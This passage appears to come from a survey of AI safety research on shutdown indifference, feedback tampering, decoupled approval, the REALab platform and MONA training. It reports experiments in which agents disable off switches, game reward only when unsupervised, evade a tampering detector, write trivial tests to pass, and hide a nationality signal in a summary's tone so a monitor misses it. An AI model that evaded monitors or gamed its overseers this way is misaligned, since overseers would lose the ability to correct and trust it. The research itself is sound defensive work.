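Compensation removes the assistant's incentive to change how often the overseer stops it, but the assistant may still gain by changing when it is stopped. In the version that Carey and Everitt analyse, compensation makes the assistant maximize its expected ordinary reward given that nobody stops it. Suppose project 1 is equally likely to be worth 9 or 1, for an average of 5. The assistant could manipulate the overseer by setting up an alarm that frightens them into stopping it whenever the project turns out to be worth 1. The project then continues only when it is worth 9, so the assistant scores 9 whether or not it is stopped.

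The assistant also has no reason to keep its off switch working. Suppose scrapping the switch gains it a tenth of a point, so that it expects 5.1 if nobody tries to stop it. The compensation then gives it 5.1 if somebody does try, even though the shutdown fails. For the same reason, a compensated agent may build helper programs that ignore stop commands. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) adds that if the compensation matches only what the agent expects once it has reached a state where people can press the button, the agent may still gain by avoiding that state or by turning itself into an agent without a button.

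The assistant also has no reason to keep the overseer informed. Suppose project 1 has a fault that matters to the overseer but doesn't lower the assistant's reward. A warning would only make a stop more likely, and the assistant is indifferent to that, so it won't write one if doing so takes any effort.

### Setting the instruction from outside

Taylor's causal indifference, proposed in 2016, deals with the off switch by making the agent prepare for both instructions. As Carey and Everitt write it, the agent maximizes

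E[ R_N | do(continue) ] + E[ R_S | do(stop) ].

Here R_N is the ordinary reward and R_S is a reward for shutting down properly. The expression do(stop) means that something outside the agent's control sets the instruction to "stop", whatever the agent has done. Both instructions always count towards the score, so the agent can't raise it by making one more likely. This is a path-specific objective with the overseer's instruction as the delicate state.

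Let R_S be −10 if the assistant keeps running after a stop command and 0 otherwise. Keeping the switch scores 5 + 0 = 5, while scrapping it scores 5.1 − 10 = −4.9. The assistant keeps the switch and avoids building helpers that ignore it.

The post *two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference* describes a physical version. A hidden mechanism has a tiny chance of blocking the button and an equal chance of pressing it, and otherwise does nothing. The AI earns reward only when the mechanism acts, and in those cases it makes no difference whether people push the button. So the AI has no reason to press the button or guard it. It will still gather resources and put off important decisions until it learns which goal applies.

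This AI plans for a world in which the button has nothing to do with what people want, so it accepts bad bets. Someone could win money from it by betting that people will press the button after a frightening incident. The other problem in the post is more serious. If the button jams, people who tried to press it may resort to bombs, which would interfere with the AI's ordinary goal. The AI therefore has an incentive to manipulate people beforehand so that they don't resist, even though it has no incentive to influence the instruction they give.

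Carey and Everitt construct a case in which both kinds of indifference fail. The agent's ordinary reward is slightly higher if it manipulates the operator, whatever instruction follows, so an agent with either kind of indifference manipulates the operator and then obeys. But the manipulated operator sometimes fails to ask for a shutdown they want, and ends up with an average utility of −1/4, compared with 0 from shutting the agent down. The proof that causal indifference keeps people in control has to assume that an indifferent agent leaves them vigilant, meaning able to ask for a shutdown when they need one, which assumes away most of the problem of manipulation.

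Causal indifference also gives the AI no reason to inform the overseer. In both imagined worlds the instruction comes from outside, so helping the overseer choose it has no value to the AI. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes has made the related objection that a good explainer must care what people understand.

At least one indifferent design has been run in simulation. In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019), an agent runs a car factory, and its reward function changes when people press a button. The agent avoided creating successors whose reward functions would make them act differently. It was indifferent to changes that wouldn't affect behaviour, such as a higher reward for electric cars when petrol cars still earned more. It also had an incentive to block outside processes that would corrupt its reward function. This incentive protects the button's effect, but it could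 also lead the agent to resist an overseer who tries to correct it by any other means.

### Learning algorithms that ignore interruptions

The designs so far assume an agent that plans with a model. For agents that learn by trial and error, indifference can come from the learning rule. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, a human shuts the robot down and carries it inside. These interruptions reduce the average reward for trying to fetch a box to 0.5, so the robot learns to stay indoors.

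Their solution is to treat an interruption as a temporary change to the robot's policy instead of a feature of its task. An agent is safely interruptible if, despite repeated interruptions, it learns to act in the way that would be best if it were never interrupted again. The chance that an interruption takes effect starts below 1 so that the robot can still explore, then approaches 1 over time.

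Q-learning has this property, but standard Sarsa doesn't, because only Sarsa's estimates reflect the actions a human imposes. A small change gives Sarsa the property by having it learn from an action drawn from its own policy instead. Orseau and Armstrong also proved a weaker result for an idealized agent that no computer could run, to show that high intelligence need not imply resistance to shutdown. They left open whether methods that search directly for a good policy can be made safe. They noted that an agent should prepare for a scheduled interruption, which this kind of indifference gives it no reason to do. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extends the idea to several agents that learn together.

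*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) attributed the difference to whether an algorithm learns about the policy it is following (on-policy) or another one (off-policy). Langlois and Everitt later showed that this explanation was wrong. A variant they call Virtual Sarsa is on-policy and still ignores interruptions, because it learns from the action its policy would have chosen. Empirical Sarsa learns from the action that took place, so it doesn't ignore interruptions.

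They compared these algorithms with evolution strategies, which try out variations of a policy and favour those that collect more reward. In one grid, a supervisor may stop the agent on its way to a goal unless the agent first disables the off switch. In another, the agent can drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its actions become random.

| Algorithm | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
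|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Yes | No |

Each algorithm gets one of the two tasks wrong. An agent that ignores interference with its actions also ignores damage to its abilities. Designers can get both tasks right by choosing which interference the algorithm treats as part of the world, if they can tell the cases apart in advance. Virtual Sarsa was also less reliable than the table suggests. Late in training, individual runs switched back and forth between strategies, probably because the learning rate was fixed.

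These results cover interruptions but not the reward. In the running example, a Q-learner indifferent to being stopped would still learn that flattery brings 9.5 points, because it updates its estimates directly from the lax overseer's grades.

### Influence without a model of the overseer

A third experiment by Langlois and Everitt tests whether an agent can learn to fool a supervisor it knows nothing about. The agent can work in a simulation or in reality, and in both it can complete its task or exploit a flaw in the reward function. The reward for completing the task is 0 in the simulation and 2 in reality, and the reward for exploiting the flaw is 1 in the simulation and 3 in reality. Before the agent acts in reality, a supervisor runs its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent's reward is −3.

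Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa tried to exploit the flaw everywhere, and the supervisor caught them every time. Empirical Sarsa learned to work in the simulation, which was unsupervised, and exploit the flaw there. Evolution strategies found the policy with the highest reward, which completes the task in the simulation and exploits the flaw in reality. Each algorithm produced the same behaviour in all 100 of its training runs. Langlois and Everitt prefer the Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa agents, even though they received the least reward, because their behaviour made the flaw in the reward function obvious.

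Evolution strategies neither model the supervisor nor plan, but they kept the variations that fooled the supervisor because those earned more reward. In the recommender simulation by Krueger and colleagues, copying the most successful networks also favoured those that had made their users more predictable. Ignorance of the overseer is therefore little protection when training selects whole policies by the reward they collect. This matters for language models because developers usually apply reinforcement learning to them with policy-gradient methods, which *AI Safety Gridworlds* lists among the methods that are not safely interruptible without modification.

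### Withholding knowledge of people

*Thoughts on Human Models* (Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant, 2019) argues that researchers should pay more attention to AI systems that work without models of humans. A system that knows little about people is worse at manipulating them. Human evaluation of such a system is also more informative, because a system that has already modelled what people approve of can get their approval without deserving it.

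The method suits tasks such as engineering problems, where designers can state the goal in physical terms. Even in those tasks, as Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge, data that people produced can carry implicit information about them. The assistant in the running example would need to know enough language to write a report about two projects, and it could hardly learn that from text without also learning how people react to what they read. Even if the method worked, the true report would lose much of its value, because a writer who knows nothing about readers can't tell what they need explained.

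Michael Cohen, Badri Vellambi and Marcus Hutter took a different approach in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2020). Their boxed myopic agent may learn about people, but its surroundings prevent most influence from increasing its reward. A human operator sits with the computer in a sealed room, reads its output and enters its rewards. Opening the door ends the episode, and the agent is designed to maximize only the current episode's rewards, so the later effects of its output on the outside world can't increase them.

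The agent still has to learn that, because of the door, outside events don't affect its reward. Cohen and colleagues prove that it eventually does, assuming that models in which outside events affect its reward need more memory than accurate models that leave them out. Their algorithm, which is theoretical rather than practical, penalizes memory use. The assumption is plausible for a well-sealed room, but the guarantee depends on it.

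The box would solve the earlier budget example, in which an assistant flattered its overseer to get a larger budget, as long as the money arrived only after the door opened. It wouldn't prevent flattery to get a better grade, because the operator enters the rewards inside the room. Flattery is still worth 9.5 points there, and the true report 7.4.

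## Decoupled approval and its test in a 3D game

Under decoupled approval, the overseer is as open to influence as the operator in the sealed room, but rates a separate action from the one the assistant takes. Training uses only that rating.

The method builds on the approval-directed agents that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed in 2014. Such an agent estimates how highly its overseer would rate each available action after thinking about it at length, and takes the one with the highest estimate. It doesn't aim at any outcome in the world. Long-term consequences affect its choices only through the overseer, who is supposed to rate an action highly if it leads to something good.

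The overseer therefore never has to write down a goal that covers every future situation, and mistakes should do less damage. If the overseer rates carelessly, the agent does mediocre work but has no separate goal that would give it a reason to hide the problem. The drawback is that the agent takes only actions that look good to both itself and the overseer. In chess, it plays the moves its overseer thinks are strong, even if it could find better ones.

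But if a real person rates each action afterwards, the action can raise its own rating. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) looked for a way to train on approval without rewarding this, and tested it with neural networks.

### Taking one action and asking about another

They start from a scheme that they consider impractical. Before each action, the agent sends the overseer a description of it, and acts only after the overseer has rated the description. The action can't affect its own rating, even if it changes the overseer. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) relies on the same order, with the agent receiving its reward after it selects an action and before it takes it. But an agent that acts several times a second can't wait for a person to rate each action.

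Decoupled approval gets a similar effect without the wait. At each step:

1. The policy draws an action to take.
2. The same policy independently draws a second action, called the query.
3. The agent takes the first action, and the overseer rates the query.
4. Training makes the query more or less likely in future, depending on the rating. The action the agent took gets neither credit nor blame.

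The two draws will sometimes match, which is allowed. If they always matched, the method would be ordinary training on approval, so it requires very little change to existing code.

Training is also myopic, meaning that each rating affects only the query it is about. The overseer therefore has to consider long-term consequences when rating, because nothing else in the training accounts for them.

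The designers need an overseer who can judge where actions would lead, including actions the agent never takes. They don't need to know how likely flattery is to work, what the overseer would have thought without the AI, or which parts of the overseer's mind are delicate.

### Why an equal shift cancels

Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 that learning is impossible in general when feedback can deviate from the truth in arbitrary ways, so Uesato and colleagues assume that influence adds the same amount to every rating the overseer might give at that moment. The amount can depend on the state of the world, and therefore on what the agent has just done, but not on which action the overseer is rating. A good mood that raises all ratings by five points satisfies this assumption, but a weakness for one kind of message doesn't, because it raises the ratings only of actions that send such messages.

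Write π(k) for the probability that the policy draws query k, δ(k) for the overseer's true approval of it, and C for the shift. The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient, the direction in which to adjust the policy's parameters. The policy-gradient method multiplies each rating by ∇ log π(k), so its average update is proportional to

E[ (δ(k) + C) ∇ log π(k) ] = E[ δ(k) ∇ log π(k) ] + E[C] × E[ ∇ log π(k) ].

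The last term splits into two factors because the query is independent of the action taken, and therefore of the shift that the action causes. The second factor is zero, because probabilities always add up to 1:

E[ ∇ log π(k) ] = Σ π(k) ∇ log π(k) = Σ ∇π(k) = ∇1 = 0.

The remaining average update is the one that an overseer immune to influence would have produced. In ordinary approval training, the overseer rates the action taken, so the shift in the rating is large exactly when the rated action causes it. The term therefore can't be split and doesn't vanish.

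In the running example, suppose that an uninfluenced overseer would rate silence at 0, the true report at 2 and flattery at −1, and that sending flattery adds 5 to the next rating. An assistant that currently chooses among the three messages at random flatters one time in three. Under decoupled training, this raises the average rating of every message by 5/3.

| Message | True approval | Ordinary approval training | Decoupled training |
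|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 0 | 0 | 1.7 |
| True report | 2 | 2 | 3.7 |
| Flattery | −1 | 4 | 0.7 |

Ordinary approval training favours flattery, which scores 4 points to the report's 2. Decoupled training favours the report by the same margins as true approval. If the assistant flatters more often, all three ratings rise by the same amount, so the margins don't change.

The report comes out best here even though the designers didn't write it into a safe policy. The overseer's ratings determine what counts as legitimate persuasion. But a lie that the overseer mistakes for a true report would get the same 2 points, so the method can distinguish the two only as well as the overseer can.

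The lax setting in the original example replaces every rating with a 10 instead of shifting it. If the laxness wears off after one rating, decoupled training still favours the report, because the uninformative tens go to all three messages equally often and only dilute the informative ratings. If the assistant sends flattery one time in three and it succeeds nine times in ten, the margins shrink by 30%. If the overseer stays lax, every rating is a 10 and the assistant learns nothing more.

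The cancellation also holds only on average. Any single rating from a flattered overseer can push the policy in the wrong direction, so influence over the overseer makes training noisier even where it adds no bias.

This result describes each step of training, unlike most of the earlier ones. Uesato and colleagues say that an algorithm has aligned update incentives if its average update never lowers the policy's expected true approval. It has aligned convergence incentives if training ends at a policy with the highest true approval. They prove the first property for a policy that mixes two fixed strategies, but they can't prove the second for neural networks in general.

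### A correction for Q-learning

Uesato and colleagues also adapted Q-learning, which estimates how good each action is and usually takes the one with the highest estimate. Drawing the query independently was not enough.

The example has two actions. The overseer rates the good action at 1 and the corrupting action at 0, but taking the corrupting action adds 10 to the next rating, whichever action is queried. The estimate for the corrupting action was higher at almost every step, even though one would expect this uniform shift to leave the good action ahead.

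The cause is a correlation that builds up as the policy changes. At each step, the agent draws the action it takes and the action it asks about independently of each other, but both draws depend on the current policy. While the estimates favour the corrupting action, the agent mostly takes and asks about that action, so most of the ratings that go into that action's estimate are about 10. When the estimates favour the good action, the agent mostly takes and asks about that one, so most of the good action's ratings are about 1. Over a whole run, the inflated ratings therefore go mostly to the corrupting action.

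The correction divides the size of each update by the probability of the query, so an action that the agent rarely asks about gets a larger update when the agent does ask. Both estimates then move at the same average rate and pick up the same share of the shift, and the difference between any two estimates provably converges to the true difference in approval. The policy-gradient method doesn't need a separate correction, because ∇ log π(k) equals ∇π(k)/π(k), which already includes the division.

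Uesato and colleagues ran each version 100 times from random starting estimates and counted the runs in which it favoured the good action more than 80% of the time. The corrected version did so in 98 runs, the uncorrected one in 15, and ordinary Q-learning on approval in none. The decoupled policy-gradient method did so in 95 runs, and failed when the starting estimates were so unfavourable that the agent never explored enough to learn.

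This example also shows that causal diagrams can mislead. A diagram of a single step has no arrow from the query to the shift, so it doesn't show that asking about the corrupting action could bring higher ratings. The corrected and uncorrected algorithms use the same feedback and differ only in the size of their updates, yet they usually learn opposite behaviour.

### Flattery that raises only its own rating

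Suppose flattery makes the overseer think better of flattery and of nothing else. The overseer then adds the 5 extra points only when the assistant has just flattered them and the query is also flattery. If the policy flatters with probability p, flattery gets an average rating of −1 + 5p, while the report's rating stays at 2. Flattery is rated higher than the report once p exceeds 0.6. Training then makes flattery more common, which raises its rating further.

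An assistant that starts well below 60% flattery can still reach it, because flattery overtakes silence at p = 0.2. If an assistant flatters 30% of the time, is silent almost all the rest, and hardly ever tries the report, flattery averages 0.5 and silence 0, so training replaces silence with flattery. The assistant can pass 60% before it has tried the report often enough to learn that the overseer prefers the report.

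Uesato and colleagues call such actions self-aggrandizing, because they raise the feedback for queries about the same action. They accept that these actions break their assumption, and that the assumption is too strong for many real settings. They suspect that a weaker guarantee might still hold if the policy is sufficiently unlikely to choose self-aggrandizing actions at each step, but leave the proof to future work. The example fits this suspicion, since flattery is rated lower than either alternative when the policy's initial chance of choosing it is below 20%.

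Decoupling can protect a rating from the effects of earlier actions, but not from the effects of the text that the overseer is rating. The overseer has to read a flattering message to rate it, and reading it is how flattery takes effect. If a flattering query earns the 5 points as soon as the overseer reads it, it gets 4 however rarely the assistant flatters, and decoupling achieves nothing. Asking for the rating before sending the message doesn't help either, because the overseer still has to read the message to rate it.

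### Movable blocks as a feedback channel

Testing the algorithms required a world in which an agent could corrupt its own feedback. In most simulations, the reward reaches the learner through a separate channel that nothing inside the simulated world can affect. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a platform without such a channel. An agent with a first-person view moves around a 3D world collecting apples, and its feedback reaches it through physical objects in the same world.

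The main object of this kind is a pair of blocks that stores a number as the distance between them along one axis. To write a number, the feedback program places one block, the offset block, at that distance from the original position of the other, the base block. The agent then reads the current distance between them. If the agent pushes the offset block, only the next reading changes, because the program repositions that block when it writes the next number. If the agent pushes the base block, all later readings are wrong by the same amount.

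Kumar and colleagues intend the blocks as a crude model of a person. A temporary error represents a momentary distortion in what a user reports, and a permanent one represents a lasting change in the user's preferences. They argue that if the agent observes the same feedback, it makes no difference to learning whether the agent has changed the user's judgment or only the user's report of it.

In this setup, tampering can be measured as the gap between the number the program wrote and the number the agent read. Uesato and colleagues counted an episode as tampering if the gap exceeded 10 at any point. This measure can't distinguish deliberate interference from accidents, so they needed to compare the results with those of an agent that had nothing to gain from moving the blocks.

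In the main task, Unlock Door, small apples worth 1 point each lie around a large room. A large apple worth 10 points is behind a door, which the agent can unlock by standing on a sensor. Taking the large apple ends the episode, so the best plan is to gather the small apples first.

The reference agent's network, rather than a person, rated the approval-trained agents' actions. The researchers had first trained the reference agent on the true rewards, through a channel it couldn't influence. An action's rating was the network's estimate of that action's value minus its average estimate over all actions. This simulated overseer was good at the task, but its ratings included no specific penalty for tampering.

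### Tampering rates and scores

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Reference agent with secure feedback | 6% | 14.8 |
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning without correction | 19% | 10.2 |
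| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |

The standard agent went straight to the blocks, carried them off and ignored the apples. It observed rewards roughly 300 times as large as those in the secure setup.

The ordinary approval agents gathered apples until their route brought them next to a block, which they then carried or threw. Because training was myopic, they had no reason to cross the room for a chance to tamper later, but they did gain from moving a block already within reach. The decoupled Q-learning agent mostly ignored the blocks, even when it had the same opportunities.

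With the policy-gradient method, most of the reduction in tampering came with ordinary approval training, which lowered it from 78% to 18%. Myopia explains only part of that drop, because the approval agents also learned from a network that had already mastered the task. Decoupling lowered tampering to 6%, which matches the rate at which the reference agent disturbed the blocks with nothing to gain. It had no clear effect on the policy-gradient agent's score, because the improvement of 0.3 points is within the variation between training runs of up to 1 point.

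With Q-learning, decoupling more than halved tampering, but the rate was still twice that of the reference agent. Uesato and colleagues suggest that the correction may work less well when a neural network produces the estimates.

Each figure is an average over only two training runs, measured over 5,000 test episodes. Tampering rates varied by less than 3% between runs, except for the standard agents, whose rates varied by 20% across three runs. So the difference between 18% and 6% is probably real, though more runs would make this more certain.

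### The detector that the agent learned to evade

The tampering detector was a neural network trained on labelled examples of tampering and normal play. Before the researchers trained an agent against it, they tested it on a standard agent that was not in its training data, and it caught every episode with tampering. Adding the detector to the reference agent's training reduced accidental tampering from 6% to 2%, with hardly any loss of score.

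The researchers then trained a standard agent with a penalty based on the detector's estimated probability of tampering. If the estimate exceeded 50%, the episode ended. The agent took longer to learn to tamper, but it eventually found a method the detector missed. It spun between the two blocks and moved each a little at a time. In 46% of episodes, it tampered without triggering the detector.

The detector was accurate on the kinds of tampering it was trained on, but penalizing them gave the agent an incentive to find another kind. Uesato and colleagues suggest combining detectors with decoupling, so that tampering the detector misses is at least not rewarded. Developers could also use a detector to decide whether to deploy a system. But if the agent is caught tampering early in training and then learns to evade the detector, the drop in alarms will make it look as if the tampering has stopped.

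### Other tasks

Uesato and colleagues also generated 1,000 random problems, each with ten states and four actions, in which some states inflated the ratings by more than the true rewards were worth. They counted an agent as successful if it earned more than 80% of the simulated overseer's own return. Decoupled policy-gradient training succeeded on every problem, while ordinary approval training succeeded on 35%.

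In a second 3D task, Seek-Avoid, the agent had to collect good objects and avoid bad ones. This time, the simulated overseer had learned to avoid tampering. Both policy-gradient approval agents tampered in only 1% of episodes, so decoupling had no visible benefit. Decoupling may be unnecessary when the overseer recognizes tampering and rates it badly. However, this overseer had learned from a penalty computed by comparing the true reward with the observed one, a comparison that isn't available to a human overseer.

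Agents that learned by imitation had more trouble with the blocks, earning only about a half or a quarter of what they earned with secure feedback. They received the demonstrator's action as a number, so a displaced block gave them a different action to imitate. Agents that learn from ratings can tolerate the same displacement because only the differences between ratings matter.

### What the blocks leave out

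The simulated overseer in these experiments was a fixed network, so the agent could not change its judgment and could corrupt only the blocks that carried its ratings. The overseer's approval was also accurate by construction, since it came from an agent trained on the true rewards. A human overseer would have to imagine the consequences of actions that never happen, which Uesato and colleagues expect to be harder than judging what did happen.

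The blocks let an agent shift all later ratings by a constant or change the current one, but not permanently raise the ratings of one kind of action. The platform therefore can't model an overseer who gradually comes to prefer flattery. Still, Uesato and colleagues say the equal-shift assumption doesn't strictly hold in REALab, so their results are some evidence that the method tolerates violations of it.

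The test also differs from human feedback in that the agents could complete their tasks without noticing that the blocks could move. Kumar and colleagues report that when the blocks were too far from the apples, agents didn't explore enough to discover tampering, so the researchers had to adjust the distance. They expect accidental tampering to be harder to avoid when the task requires talking to the overseer than when it involves only inanimate objects.

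A low tampering rate can also come from ignorance. Çağatan and Zhao saw this with a large language model in a text gridworld where stepping on a certain tile could interrupt the agent. The model scored well for not resisting interruption, but only because it walked onto the tile, mistaking it for something to collect. In REALab, the standard agent's 78% tampering rate at least shows that an agent could learn to tamper.

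Training took roughly 100 million steps, far more than people could rate. Uesato and colleagues mention earlier approval-based systems that learned a bowling video game and simple 3D levels from under 15 minutes of human feedback, but those systems did not use decoupling.

### Language models

No published experiment appears to train a language model with the full method. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) comes closest in its reasoning. It argues that users should rate an assistant's individual actions instead of their overall satisfaction. An action's rating then doesn't depend on how the action changes what users want later, so training doesn't reinforce such changes. The paper calls decoupling "a particularly pure version of process-based feedback". But without a separate query, an action can still raise its own rating by influencing the user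 before they rate it. *MONA* (2025) likewise trains language models one step at a time without separating the query from the action.

*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* tested another kind of decoupling on models of 7 to 8 billion parameters that graded their own outputs. On a summarization task, when the model's grade determined the reward, the average grade exceeded the measured quality by about 0.92 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the measured quality determined the reward instead, the gap was still about 0.55. Removing the model's grade from the reward requires a trustworthy measure of quality, whereas decoupled approval is meant for cases where the only available ratings come from someone the model can influence.

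Everitt and colleagues suggested giving the agent richer data about the reward channel alongside their 2017 impossibility proof. *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One* (2026) tests this by giving language models a verified record to check the channel against. The models could explain the right choice and still act greedily, so better information about a corrupted channel doesn't guarantee better behaviour. Decoupling instead changes which behaviour training reinforces, without requiring the model to diagnose anything.

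Researchers could test this directly by sampling two replies to each user, sending one, and training the model on ratings of the other. They could then compare how much it flatters with how much a model trained on ratings of the replies it sent does. If the same users gave the ratings over many conversations, the test would also show whether the users' standards had shifted equally for all replies or mainly for flattering ones.

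## One-step training with far-sighted approval

Decoupled approval can't stop a message from swaying the overseer who must read it to rate it. But developers can exclude all later ratings from the message's reward. Then, if flattery makes an overseer more generous for a week, the higher ratings that week don't increase the reward for the flattery.

In January 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a training method built on this idea, called myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA). The optimization is myopic because it treats each step as if it were the last, while the approval is non-myopic because the overseer rates a step by how useful it looks for everything still to come. Some agents in REALab had already learned from one-step approval, but the MONA researchers tested it on language models and compared it with ordinary training on the same rewards.

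### The two objectives

Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with everything that follows it. In state sᵢ, it looks for the action a with the highest expected value of

r(sᵢ, a) + γ r(sᵢ₊₁, aᵢ₊₁) + γ² r(sᵢ₊₂, aᵢ₊₂) + …

up to the end of the episode. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. MONA looks for the action with the highest value of

rᴵ(sᵢ, a) + rᴬ(sᵢ, a).

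Here rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves prospects for the rest of the task. Without rᴬ, this would be ordinary reinforcement learning with γ = 0.

Ordinary agents and MONA agents can both follow long plans. An ordinary agent learns by trial and error which early actions lead to later rewards, even if nobody understands why. A MONA agent, by contrast, learns to take an early action only if it brings an immediate reward or the overseer expects it to help.

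The change to the training code is small. Developers collect complete runs as usual, cut them into single steps, add the approval to each step's reward and apply a normal policy-gradient update. If the agent flatters the overseer at step 1 and an overseer swayed by the flattery gives it a high mark at step 5, the mark reinforces only the agent's action at step 5, not the flattery.

Suppose the assistant in the running example sends its message and then does two pieces of work instead of one, while the overseer's setting stays the same and an uninfluenced overseer would again rate silence at 0, the true report at 2 and flattery at −1. Ordinary training adds the rewards for the work to the message's rating, but MONA leaves them out.

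| Message | Ordinary training | MONA | MONA, if flattery sways its own rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 0 + 10 = 10 | 0 | 0 |
| True report | 2 + 14.8 = 16.8 | 2 | 2 |
| Flattery | −1 + 19 = 18 | −1 | 4 |

Ordinary training teaches the assistant to flatter even though the overseer disapproves, because two lenient grades outweigh one bad rating. MONA teaches it to send the report. The last column assumes the flattery works while the overseer is still reading, so it adds the 5 points from the previous section, and MONA then teaches flattery too.

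### No incentive across steps

*MONA* states the guarantee in terms of instrumental control incentives. In the diagram for an ordinary agent, paths run from each action through all later states to all later rewards, so the agent can have an incentive to control any of those states or rewards. In the diagram for a MONA agent, an action's only paths to the agent's objective run through the state it immediately produces to that step's reward and approval, so the agent has no incentive to control anything later, including the overseer's later judgments.

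As a definition of not manipulating the overseer, MONA requires that the agent gain nothing at any step by changing how the overseer will judge later steps. Cohen and colleagues got a similar guarantee for whole episodes by locking the operator in a room. MONA doesn't require this isolation or a forecast of how the overseer might change, but the overseer must be able to look at a step and predict whether it will help.

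The definition doesn't cover influence within a step. The paper acknowledges that the agent still has an incentive to make a rater believe that its action will turn out well, and that MONA can't prevent sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they already believe, when a chatbot is rewarded for each reply separately. One-step training also leaves a more mundane problem in place. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) trained language models on single replies scored by a reward model, and the models learned to exploit patterns that the reward model overrated. Training over whole conversations didn't help, because the models exploited the same patterns there.

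Even without the incentive, a trained model might still scheme. *MONA* mentions two ways this could happen. Each step towards the scheme might happen to look best to the overseer. Or the model might have picked up goals of its own, and work out that a certain action now would commit its later self to them. Training doesn't reward this reasoning, but it might, for other reasons, favour models that reason this way. The AI researcher Richard Ngo had raised a similar objection to myopic training in 2020.

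### How long a step is

A step ends when the agent receives a reward, or any response from its environment that its next action could take into account. For a chatbot, one reply is a natural step. For an agent that browses the web, it might be one request to a server.

The length of a step determines how much the definition rules out. If each message is a step, the assistant gains nothing by flattering now to get a better grade later. If the message and the two pieces of work count as one step, with one reward at the end, MONA is the same as ordinary training, and flattery again scores highest, with 18 points. Similarly, if a full day of working alone counts as one step, an agent could spend the first hour influencing how its supervisor will judge the work it does in the last hour.

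The researchers advise designers to keep each step small enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately and, by a safe margin, too small for the agent to do unacceptable harm in a single step. They admit that nobody knows how small that is for a strongly superhuman system. A very persuasive system might need only one message to do such harm.

Designers can also keep the steps short and let the agent optimize over several at a time, using approval to account for whatever comes after. This usually makes the agent more capable and gives it more room for schemes, but not always. In one small decision problem in the paper, an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 points, while one that looks two steps ahead earns −91. An agent with a short horizon can also end up carrying out a longer scheme if the first part pays well in the short run. For these reasons, the researchers couldn't prove that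 a given horizon rules out a given class of schemes.

### Writing one's own exam

The experiments concern reward hacking, which means earning a high reward through behaviour the designers wouldn't want if they understood it. A hack is multi-step if it needs at least two steps to work. Depending on the environment, the agent influences a set of tests, a summary it will read later, or a camera. None of the three environments contains a person whose opinions can change.

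In the first environment, a language model (Gemini 1.5 Flash) writes ten tests for a programming problem and then writes a program to pass them. A second copy of the model, which doesn't learn, scores the tests for validity and correctness but not for how much of the problem they cover. The program's reward depends on how many of the tests it passes, with a small penalty for length. The tests correspond to the overseer's setting in the running example, because the tests the agent writes in the first step become the standard for judging its program in the second.

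The researchers trained on 649 problems and held back 500 for evaluation. They told the model to act as a bad programmer because it was already so well trained in coding that it would otherwise have had little left to learn. They ran each method ten times. The methods used identical rewards and differed only in whether the program's reward also reinforced the tests.

After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was writing the same trivial test ten times. On a sorting task, it tested only a list already in order, and its program returned the list unchanged. Later it mostly repeated one test and had the program return a constant. On the sorting task, the MONA agent called Python's sorting function. It earned less observed reward than the ordinary agent but did better on separate, high-quality tests. Both agents had tried easy tests during training, so the MONA agent had come across the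 trick but didn't adopt it.

In some runs, the MONA agent wrote a program that checked for each test input and returned the expected answer. MONA gave no protection against this one-step trick, so the designers had to patch the reward with a penalty for long programs, which removed the incentive for it.

### Loan decisions with a hidden signal

In the second environment, the same kind of model reads a loan application, writes a summary, and then accepts or rejects the loan from the summary alone. It isn't supposed to use the applicant's nationality. A monitor, also a copy of the model, reduces the reward for the summary if it mentions or hints at nationality. The researchers generated the applications so that nationality always predicts the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicts it only 70% of the time. A correct decision earns 1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that ignores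 nationality can average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

Over five runs of each method, the ordinary agent's score was close to perfect and the MONA agent's was about 0.4. The monitor almost never flagged either agent. When the researchers changed only the nationality in the applications, the ordinary agent's score fell sharply, while the MONA agent's barely changed.

The ordinary agent had learned to signal the applicant's nationality through the tone of its summary. One application came from a teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113. When the teacher was Welsh, and the correct answer in the biased data was to accept the loan, the agent praised a very low debt-to-income ratio. When the teacher was English, with the same figures, it warned of an extremely low disposable income. In other cases, the agent made an application look worse by emphasizing missing information, such as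 a credit history.

One experiment suggests that the monitor wasn't what made the agent hide the signal. Because of a sign error, the researchers rewarded the agent for mentioning nationality, but it still left nationality out and encoded it in the tone. They suspect that the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training, so it learned to encode it in the tone first.

They also checked whether the trick took two steps, by having an untrained copy of the model make the decision from the agent's summaries. Early in training, the copy did nearly as well as the agent. The first step was almost enough, because a gloomy summary led any reader to refuse the loan. Later the agent did much better than the copy, because it had learned to read its own signals.

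The early version is more troubling for anyone worried about influence on people. The agent had learned how its reader reacts to tone and used that knowledge to get the decision it aimed for, in a summary that gave the monitor nothing to flag.

### Blocking the camera

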